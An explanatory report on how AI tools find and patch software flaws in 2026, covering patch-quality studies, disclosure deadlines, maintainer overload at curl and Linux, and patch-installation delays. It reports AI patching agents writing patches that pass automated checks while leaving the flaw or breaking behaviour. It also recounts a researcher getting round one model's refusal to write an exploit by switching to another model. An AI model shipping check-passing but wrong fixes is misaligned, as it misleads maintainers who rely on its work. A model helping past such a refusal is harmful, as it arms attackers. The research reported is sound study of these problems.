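DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important real-world software, with up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team. When the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA tracked how the teams worked with maintainers, but the article doesn't give the number of fixes that maintainers accepted, which could be much lower than 83.

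A later project gives some idea of how maintainers respond. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) reported that maintainers had already accepted 37 of the company's patches into their projects' code. The company had opened 64 public pull requests, or proposed changes, and more than 30 projects had joined. But the accepted work included new tests, security tools and features as well as repairs, and the company's engineers were closely involved, so these figures don't give an acceptance rate for automatic security patches.

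The teams had to change their systems for work outside the contest. Maintainers need reports that people can read, while the contest needed data for a scoring program. For its work on medical devices, Trail of Bits built an entirely new system, because device makers usually supply firmware as machine code without source code. Organisations were slow to adopt the tools. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure.

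### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

Suppose Parrot crashes on the number 5,000, and a model patches it by adding a line that rejects any number above 1,000. Parrot now rejects the original message and passes all its tests, but the flaw remains. A stranger who sends "hello" and the number 900 still receives 895 characters of the printer's memory.

A patch can also fix the flaw but break something else. Suppose some old computers send "hello" with the number 3 because they need only the first three letters back. A patch that rejects any number different from the word's length will protect the memory, but those computers will then treat the printer as offline. If no test covers such a request, the system won't detect the problem.

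Mistakes like these are common. Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents, both using a language model from early 2025, on the contest's 63 flaws. The agents were given the inputs that triggered the flaws. Experts then reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check. They judged 20 of 53 patches (38 percent) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to be wrong, and 26 of 57 (46 percent) from a simpler agent taken from Atlantis. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. When a program looped forever, agents often set an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions instead of correcting the loop.

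Some of the finalists' complete systems did better. About 84 percent of the patches Atlantis submitted were correct, as were 79 percent of Buttercup's. All the patches from Artiphishell, a university team's system, were correct, perhaps because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. It also submitted relatively few patches, and Zhang and colleagues suspect it happened to attempt easier flaws.

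Newer models have reduced the problem. In February 2026, members of the winning team gave the same 63 flaws to ten combinations of coding agents and models. The best combinations fixed about 45 correctly, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test, according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). But about 20 percent of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, compared with about 40 percent for the weakest combination. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them are unreliable.

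The reviewers read all 630 patches and found 145 that had passed the checks but were wrong. The most common fault, in 55 of them, was changing how the program normally worked. Another 38 treated the symptom and left the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. In one Wireshark challenge, many agents wrote patches that still relied on a length supplied by the incoming message, the same mistake as Parrot's.

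Team Atlanta gave another agent patches from three different combinations and told it to choose the best. The results generally matched or beat those of the best single combination, and adding more than three candidates brought little benefit. A patch that corrects the cause tends to look simpler than one that adds extra checks.

Success rates also vary greatly with the test. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities and found only 24.8 percent fully correct. It counted a patch as correct if it compiled, blocked the known trigger and passed the project's tests. Those checks can miss the mistakes that Team Atlanta's reviewers caught, so the true share may be lower. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same weakness in benchmark scores more generally.

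### The FLAWED study

The most pessimistic large study came from the password-manager company 1Password in August 2026. The researchers called the AI-generated patches FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". They chose six serious vulnerabilities whose complete fixes involved several files, functions or code paths, including the Linux kernel vulnerability known as Copy Fail. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, co-author Keith Hoodlet explained that all six were less than two months old, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

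In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, using nine prompts under three arrangements. In the first it had a single attempt, in the second it could revise its patch after automatic checks, and in the third it could explore freely. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the right fix, as a mistaken bug report might. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch, which left 6,080.

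In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), only 26 percent of the LLM-written patches fixed the vulnerability without causing other problems. Another 20 percent fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 54 percent left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. Accurate guidance raised the share of clean fixes only to 31 percent, while wrong guidance cut it to 15 percent.

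The researchers had expected more than 67 percent to succeed. But they had selected difficult repairs, so a one-line fix like Parrot's would not have qualified. Team Atlanta's agents also received an input that reliably triggered each flaw and had up to three attempts at each patch. The two studies are therefore compatible. Current models can repair many simple flaws but do much worse when a flaw has several causes or an attacker can reach it by several routes.

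The study's method of judging success is open to serious criticism. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out that the two models graded the patches, including their own, and that their grades matched human reviewers' only 65.9 percent of the time, according to the study. The graders also treated the maintainers' official fixes as correct, although the first official fix for Copy Fail contained a bug. Of the models' patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same bug, and the graders caught it in only 24.

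The blog's accusation of deliberate disinformation goes well beyond this evidence. Its most specific corrections also make the AI patches look worse. The study reported new vulnerabilities in about 4.5 percent of patches, and counting the 224 cases it missed would raise that to roughly 8 percent. The blog's stronger point is that the study never measured how often people's first patches succeed. The Linux developers' first official fix for Copy Fail contained the same mistake as many of the AI patches.

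The exact figure of 26 percent therefore deserves little weight, but the kinds of failure are consistent with those expert reviewers found in the contest's patches. Newer models may also do better. The study didn't include Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, according to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. 1Password has since acknowledged that its restrictions may have limited what the agents could achieve.

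### The cost of checking

Human review remains the expensive part of automatic repair. In 1Password's study, each attempt to write and automatically check a patch cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code on flaws from the contest, the model cost $119.53 in total, but checking the 53 patches that had passed the automatic checks by hand took a person-week, or about 45 minutes per patch.

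## How findings are checked, reported and fixed by maintainers

Several jobs still need a person, including checking patches. Before anyone repairs Parrot, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and find out whether the maintainer already knows about it. Security teams call this triage, and at some open-source projects it now takes longer than the repair.

### From a finding to a public notice

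Suppose an AI agent reports that Parrot leaks memory when the sender's number is too large. A reviewer first reproduces the flaw by building the same version of Parrot, sending the same message and checking for the leak. The reviewer then rates the severity, which depends on both the code and how people use the program. The leak may be critical if Parrot answers anyone on the internet, but it matters less if Parrot answers only computers in the same office.

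The next step is to search for duplicates. This can take careful reading, because a report about the number 5,000 and another about a leaked password may describe the same flaw.

The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the details secret until a patch exists or an agreed deadline passes. During this period, called an embargo, the maintainer confirms the report again, writes and tests a patch, and works out which older versions contain the flaw. The maintainer then releases a new version with an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and which version to install.

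Much of this time can be spent waiting. Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline of a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The security company Wiz found it with the help of AI on 19 August 2026. Within two days its researchers had confirmed that a stranger could use it to run commands on sites built with Drupal or WordPress. They reported it on 24 August, but the PHP team didn't acknowledge the report until 21 September. Patched versions came out on 21 October.

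### The 90-day convention

Without a deadline for publishing a reported flaw, a company could leave it unrepaired for years without its customers knowing. If the deadline is too short, the finder publishes the flaw before a fix exists. The usual compromise is to publish 90 days after the report, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Google and Microsoft quarrelled in 2015 when Google stuck to its 90-day deadline and published a flaw, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

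Google's Project Zero had its own version, "90 + 30". If Parrot's maintainer released a patch on day 47, Project Zero waited another 30 days and published the details on day 77. Project Zero replaced this policy on 13 November 2026 and now publishes on day 90 whether or not a patch exists (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. One reason for the change is that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with each company over whether a flaw counts as fixed. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years.

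Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

All these deadlines start when the maintainer receives the report, so a flaw still waiting in the finder's queue has no deadline.

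### Anthropic's open-source findings

Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives the best public view of these queues. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real vulnerabilities and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. The reviewers therefore rejected fewer than a tenth as false alarms but downgraded almost a third of the real ones. Anthropic projected from these rates that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove high or critical, which assumes that the unreviewed findings are as likely to be so as the reviewed ones.

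Anthropic also said that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. These figures don't continue the series above, because the 530 include flaws that Anthropic reported without outside review and whose severity only the model had assessed. Dividing 75 by all 23,019 candidates would give a misleading 0.3 percent, since most of those candidates had never been reported to maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

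Anthropic said the number of patches was low because many reports were still inside the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers receiving the reports were already overworked. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to the missing details. In June, VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings were still secret after Anthropic's own deadline had passed.

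Anthropic (2026) updated its public dashboard on 2 November, and the newer figures help to test the explanation. The dashboard counts flaws of every severity, so its figures should be compared with the all-severity counts for May. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) preserve those counts.

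| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The 90-day window no longer explains much of the lack of patches. Every flaw reported by 22 May had passed its ninetieth day by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60 percent of them would still have no known patch.

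The real situation is probably somewhat better. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, and the May total may include some of them. Fixes that maintainers don't announce are also easy to miss. And 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms that don't need a patch. Still, maintainers hadn't replied to about 1,450 reports. In mid-November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after their deadline, and it gave the maintainers responsible another 30 days.

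Outsiders can check some of this later through Anthropic's public ledger. Each entry is a cryptographic fingerprint of a finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm that the details match once Anthropic publishes them. VulnCheck found the ledger almost unchanged nearly three weeks after its launch, but by 2 November it held 7,349 entries.

Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. Open-source maintainers patched about 23 a week of the flaws Anthropic reported to them between May and November. Anthropic says this is because a business can change its own code directly, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a private exchange of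 reports. That is plausible, but the ratio between the two rates means little because Anthropic didn't say how many businesses took part, how serious their flaws were or who checked the patches.

### curl

The clearest example of how AI-generated reports affect maintainers is curl, which has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent much of 2025 complaining about flaws that AI had invented, including in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). One report, which the team still had to check, named a function that didn't exist and included made-up output from a crash that never happened. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, hoping to remove the incentive to submit false ones.

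Then the reports became more accurate. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. He put the share describing confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 or 16 percent, at least as high as before AI, and more of the rest described ordinary bugs. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, and twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports had practically gone.

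Accurate reports take longer to check than bad ones. A report about a made-up function is easy to dismiss, but when a report is long and technically correct, the team has to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from the bug. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) estimated in October that this takes hours to days per issue. At the April rate, the team reads six or seven reports for each vulnerability it confirms. Mythos Preview's scan of curl in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned.

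Many reports are also duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. Maintainers can receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row, which Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, has also seen, according to etn.se's *New problem*.

The reports rarely include a fix, but Stenberg says fixing a flaw is usually quick once the team has confirmed it. For curl, then, better judgement about which bugs matter would save more time than attached patches.

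The work does make curl safer. AI tools that the project chose to run led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year, and no high-severity flaw reported since 2023 has been confirmed. But Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week, wrote in May that he was working more than ever and might soon have to cut back.

Smaller projects have the same problem and fewer people to handle it. The file-copying tool rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. Willison (2026) quotes rclone's maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, as saying that about three-quarters of them contained something worth attention. The wait for a CVE number also grew from two or three days to three or four weeks.

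### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has far more developers than curl, but they have struggled too. Researchers found about 500 CVEs per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). The kernel's maintainers received two or three security reports a week two years ago and five to ten a day in 2026. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds called their private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

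Most of these CVEs are minor or affect obsolete hardware, so the maintainers have deleted a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, a system for sending data over telephone lines. Together, the deleted code had contained dozens of CVEs. Deletion removes undiscovered flaws along with the known ones, but it works only for code that hardly anyone needs.

BPF is the part of the kernel that lets small, pre-checked programs run inside it. In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) passed on a claim in November by BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true", that most other areas hadn't reached that point, and that readers shouldn't hold their breath. His message is much more cautious than the headline about a peak in AI-prompted patches.

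It also gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the BPF backlog was or how fast it is shrinking. Starovoitov's name is on 40 of the changes in that test release, which suggests progress may depend on one unusually productive maintainer. A shorter list of known reports also doesn't show how many flaws are still undiscovered.

### Attempts to lighten the load

One remedy is to send maintainers a patch with the report. Over three days in August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The serious findings came with a draft patch and a separate review of it. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* gives more credit to the preparation. Before the scans, 75 project committees wrote down what their software is supposed to protect, whom it trusts and which risks it leaves to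 the user. This cut the cost of scanning by about a fifth and removed findings that the maintainers would have rejected. Curl's reports lack this kind of judgement. But the foundation said only that repairs were under way and did not say how many patches had been accepted, so the scans are better evidence of good reports than of faster fixes.

Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that Google's patching agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. That is about ten a month across all the projects. A maintainer still has to read each fix because automatic checks let many wrong patches through.

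Another remedy is to pay outsiders for triage, though this can cost far more than the search. Stenberg's October slides include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

The six firms that Anthropic hired have done much of this work, and 94 percent of the candidates they had reviewed by November were real. But they haven't kept up. Between May and November, the number of confirmed findings grew by about 4,300 while the number of candidates grew by about 15,000. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through the firms, so paid triage has protected maintainers from false alarms in little more than a third of cases. In October, Anthropic began to offer free scans that avoid this queue by sending findings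 straight from the model to projects that sign up (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*, 2026). The service is only for projects that can already keep up with their serious reports, so it excludes those in the most trouble.

Money for maintainers themselves is harder to find. The Linux Foundation brought in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, brought in $2.4 million. Anthropic's help with triage goes mainly through Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. Alpha-Omega's results so far are uneven. It gave Apache's committees a tool for writing their threat models and ran early scans that persuaded Apache to go further. It also offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview, but that didn't arrive for weeks, and somebody else eventually ran the scan for him.

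Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra plan. Free tools don't give projects more people to read the reports, though. Stenberg would like the companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts, so the project can hire more developers. He doesn't expect many to do so.

The easiest way to relieve overloaded maintainers is to send them reports more slowly. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to do this because they needed time to design patches, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* now commits the company to seek agreement on a manageable pace before it sends a project a large batch. This protects maintainers from burnout and makes them less likely to accept a bad patch because they are tired. But the software remains vulnerable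 while the flaws wait in Anthropic's queue, where no deadline applies and maintainers can't choose to fix the worst one first.

### Whether secrecy still protects users

Waiting is safe only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps to maintain the programming language OCaml, argued in August that even a hint may now be enough for them to find it. Suppose Parrot's maintainer posts a proposed change publicly and asks colleagues for comments on "length handling in replies". An attacker who would otherwise have had to search all of Parrot can now tell an AI agent to examine a few lines.

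Madhavapeddy's evidence came from a similar case, in which developers shared a security patch for discussion before releasing it. Within about ten minutes, a website running the software received probes for that type of flaw. He also gave AI agents a rough description of the problem, and they found a way to exploit it. One model refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The experiment is more convincing evidence than the probes, although Madhavapeddy knew there was a flaw to find. Automated scanners try common tricks on websites all day, so the ten-minute timing could be a coincidence. A project can keep attackers from studying an unreleased patch by preparing the fix in private and releasing it immediately. That wouldn't stop an attacker who hears roughly what the flaw is, because Madhavapeddy's agents needed no more than that to produce an exploit. He could have used it long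 before users had a patch. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), he concluded that open-source projects need to patch and release faster.

Rediscovery is a bigger threat to embargoes because people can find the same flaw without any hint. If three people report the same curl flaw in a week, a fourth may have found it and told nobody. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and gives this as a reason for its shorter deadlines. Some maintainers would go further. In April Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security list archived by Openwall (2026) that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw that AI had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. He also thought nobody should use a language model to write a patch during an embargo, which would rule out much of the help that Apache and Anthropic offer.

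The software companies that Project Zero consulted objected that publishing sooner would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers who hadn't found them. They also said it would push developers to fix flaws with deadlines before more dangerous ones without them, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has some short-term value, which is why Google is shortening its limit in steps. This gradual approach seems stronger for now. Duplicate reports show that some flaws are easy to find twice, but nobody has published the share of embargoed flaws that attackers find independently, and dropping embargoes would expose every embargoed flaw.

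Google and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold a flaw's details once a patch is out. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before publishing the details, to give users time to update. Google's present rule gives a similar delay when a maintainer releases a patch on day 47, because the details stay private until day 90. From 2028, Google will publish on day 30, so a maintainer who needs all 30 days will release the patch on the day the details become public.

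## The delay between a released patch and an installed one

Patch latency is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system. Installing a patch may take the people who run the software only minutes, but the work around it can take weeks.

### The steps from release to installation

Suppose a hospital has 400 printers that run Parrot. When the patch comes out, the technicians first have to learn that they have Parrot. Parrot is a small component inside the printers' software, so its name may not appear in any purchase record. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now requires federal agencies to keep identifying and tagging every system that outsiders can reach, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

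Next, the technicians rank the patch against the others waiting. A severity score is only a rough guide. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) describes an Adobe update that fixed several flaws with the highest possible score, 10. Adobe gave the update only its second-highest priority and knew of no attacks that used the flaws.

The technicians then test the patch on a few printers, in case it stops some of the hospital's older computers from printing. If the test goes well, a manager approves the change, and the technicians wait to install the patch until a maintenance window, an agreed period when the printers can be out of service. Afterward, they check that every printer runs the new version, because some may have been switched off and others may need a restart.

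If a hospital takes two days to find the printers that need a patch, one to prioritize the patch, five to test it and two to get approval, ten days pass before technicians can install anything. With one maintenance window a week, they may have to wait up to seven more. Better tools could shorten the search and the tests, but not the wait for a window, because they wouldn't make ward staff willing to lose their printers more often.

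### Why a release starts a race

Attackers can find Parrot's flaw by comparing its old and new code. When a company keeps its source code secret, they can compare the old and new versions of the finished program instead. Childs reviews each month's patches for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, and writes that AI is better at such comparisons than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack.

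The hospital has to finish every step on all 400 printers before an attack, because an attacker needs only one that the technicians haven't reached.

Attackers were already using only one of the roughly 1,090 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November 2026. Childs takes this as a sign that attackers are using fewer zero-days, but not that they are attacking less, since they can study the patches after release and begin their attacks then.

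### Fixes that are public but not released

Sometimes attackers can study a fix before users have anything to install. Most projects keep a main copy of their code, where developers prepare the next version, and separate copies of the versions people already use. Suppose Parrot's maintainer adds the missing check to the main copy, which will become version 3, while every printer runs version 2. The maintainer also has to copy the fix into version 2, which is called backporting, and release an update. If the maintainer forgets, the newest version the hospital can install still has the flaw, and attackers can use the public record of changes to find it.

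Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca Security, used an automated scanner to search open-source projects for security fixes that were never backported to older releases. Nisimi told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that the scanner found thousands, including fixes for serious flaws in well-known projects. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. In many cases the note attached to the change cited a security advisory by number, which made the missing backport easy to spot.

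Nisimi blames the way small projects work. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, so somebody has to decide where each fix should go. Some projects have a label meant to trigger automatic copying of a fix to those versions, but developers forget to apply it or the automation fails. Nisimi didn't say how many of the thousands of results others had confirmed, so the total may include false alarms.

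Statistics on patch latency miss this problem because they measure time only from a patch's release. A hospital that installs every update on the first day would have a perfect record even if it had 400 vulnerable printers for which no update had been released. But these flaws should be among the easiest to repair, since the maintainer has already written the fix.

### How long organisations take

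The most detailed recent figures, from Verizon's 2026 breach report, cover flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. CyberScoop reported that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2024. The median time to fix one fully was 43 days.

Some systems go unpatched for much longer. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the data behind part of the Verizon report, which came from more than a billion records held by the security company Qualys. Qualys counts instances, so one flaw on 400 printers counts as 400. In 2025, 35 percent of instances were still open four weeks after CISA added the flaw to its list, up from 27 percent the year before. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being repaired soon.

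Qualys also found that the median time from detecting an instance of a flaw to closing it was nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably longer because Verizon measured how long it took to fix a flaw completely. Both figures would be correct if the hospital patched half its printers within nine days and the last one on day 43.

Flaws that attackers aren't known to be using probably stay open longer, because organisations have less reason to hurry. The four weeks also start on the day CISA listed the flaw, which may be long after the patch came out.

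Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies need automatic repair, an approach Qualys promotes. Verizon's researchers similarly suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for any process that depends on human checks, maintenance windows and approvals. But Qualys's own figures show that organisations now patch far more than they did. Over four years, instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and those still open after four weeks grew from 31 million to 184 million. Organisations therefore closed about 38 million instances within four weeks in the first year and 343 million in the last, nine times as many. The share still open after four weeks fell from 45 to 35 percent.

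Organisations fell behind only in 2025, when the number of instances rose by 78 percent and the number closed within four weeks rose by about 59 percent. Early patching also grew but didn't keep up. Organisations closed 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaws, 30 percent more than in 2024, but the share they closed early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent. These totals don't measure labour directly, because one update can close many instances and Qualys may also have scanned more computers each year. They do suggest that patching capacity can grow, though perhaps not as fast as AI can find flaws. All the data also predate the 2026 surge, so delays could be worse today.

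### How soon attacks begin

Time-to-exploit is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. The security company Rapid7 put the average at three days for the third quarter of 2026, with 71 percent of exploitation starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity. Attackers could use 34 of them without a password or any action by a user.

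Three days is much less than the nine days organisations took to close a typical instance of a flaw in 2025, or the 43 they took to fix a flaw everywhere. When attackers want to use a flaw, they usually start before organisations have fixed it.

But Rapid7's figures cover only flaws that attackers used. Suppose attackers use ten of 1,000 disclosed flaws, seven of them within a week. Then 70 percent of exploitation starts within a week, but a flaw picked at random from the 1,000 has only a 0.7 percent chance of being used that soon. Rapid7's 43 flaws also came from a very large pool. Companies disclosed 8,539 flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter alone, according to Rapid7 (2026).

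Recent figures can also make attacks look faster than they are, because the slow cases haven't happened yet. If an attacker first uses a September flaw the following March, a report published in October can't include it. The average time to first attack for September's flaws will rise once that case is counted.

It also matters whether the new three-day figure is a median or a mean. For flaws disclosed in 2025, Rapid7 reported a median of 5 days between publication and entry in CISA's list, but a mean of 28.5 days, because a few slow cases pulled the mean up. If the three-day figure is a median, some attacks may have started months after disclosure. If it is a mean, then because 29 percent of the attacks took over a week to start, the other 71 percent must have started little more than a day after disclosure on average.

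The first known attack may involve only one victim, so an organisation that patches on day nine isn't necessarily too late. Even so, a fixed monthly schedule is too slow for the few flaws that attackers use, though it may be fast enough for most of the others. Organisations have difficulty telling the two groups apart on the day the patches arrive.

### Microsoft's monthly releases

Installing patches promptly has become harder as their number has grown. Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes once a month, on what administrators call Patch Tuesday. The table shows how the monthly total rose from around 100.

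| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed by Microsoft |
|---|---|
| April | 164 |
| May | 120 |
| June | 200 |
| July | 570 |
| August | 400 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,415 |
| November | 1,093 |

The figures up to September come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026), October's from gHale's *November’s Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), and November's from Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Counting methods differ slightly, and another count for July is 622. Microsoft warned its customers that month to expect more updates because it was using AI agents to find flaws. By November it had fixed more than 5,100 flaws that year.

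Windows accounted for 723 of Microsoft's 974 fixes in September. Microsoft combines its Windows fixes into large updates, so a computer may need only one restart even when there are ten times as many fixes. But administrators have more to test, because any of those fixes could stop another program from working. An administrator who finds a problem usually has to accept or refuse the whole update, including hundreds of fixes that work.

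Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, told CyberScoop that AI is "creating larger haystacks, but it isn’t finding more needles". In this view, still only a few flaws can harm a particular organisation. Consistent with this, few flaws were already under attack when their patches were released, with two in September, according to Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026), and one in November. But Childs's point about patches also applies here, because attackers may start using some of the other flaws once they have studied the fixes, and a bigger release gives them more to choose from.

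### Faster cycles, more staff and shorter deadlines

Software suppliers can release patches more often. Canonical, which makes the Linux-based operating system Ubuntu, announced in September that it was moving to a single two-week cycle for Ubuntu kernel updates. It also aims to give users a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, according to a company blog post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). A workaround might be to switch off the faulty feature until the patch is ready. Workarounds may help more than the shorter cycle, because an organisation with one maintenance window a month can't install an update every two weeks.

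Large companies can hire more people. Bank of America reportedly assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos and other AI models (PYMNTS, *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The contractors are temporary staff who work through patches and other fixes, according to Kobie's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (2026). Few organisations could afford this, and the need for so many people shows that much of the work is still manual, even at a rich bank.

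Automatic updates remove most of the manual work. If the hospital lets its printers install each new version of Parrot as soon as it appears, nobody has to rank the patch, approve it or wait for a maintenance window. Automatic updates suit a web browser, which can restart in seconds. They are riskier for the printers because the hospital no longer tests the patch first, and a faulty update could stop all 400 in one night.

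Governments can order agencies to patch sooner. In June 2026 CISA issued a directive that sets deadlines for US federal agencies according to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those already used in attacks?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system?

If the answer to all four is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least urgent fixes can wait until the system's next major upgrade. An agency can also change its deadline by reducing the danger, such as by disconnecting the system from the internet.

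Under CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases, an agency should determine within two hours of a flaw's addition to the list whether it needs an emergency response. The agency should then save the contents of the computer's memory before installing the patch, because a restart would erase evidence of a break-in. A report on the investigators' findings is due within 72 hours.

The directive is meant to reduce patching work as well as speed it up. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. This seems a better response to the surge than asking agencies to patch everything faster. But when there are very many vulnerabilities, 1 percent can still be a lot of emergencies. Tod Beardsley,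 who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

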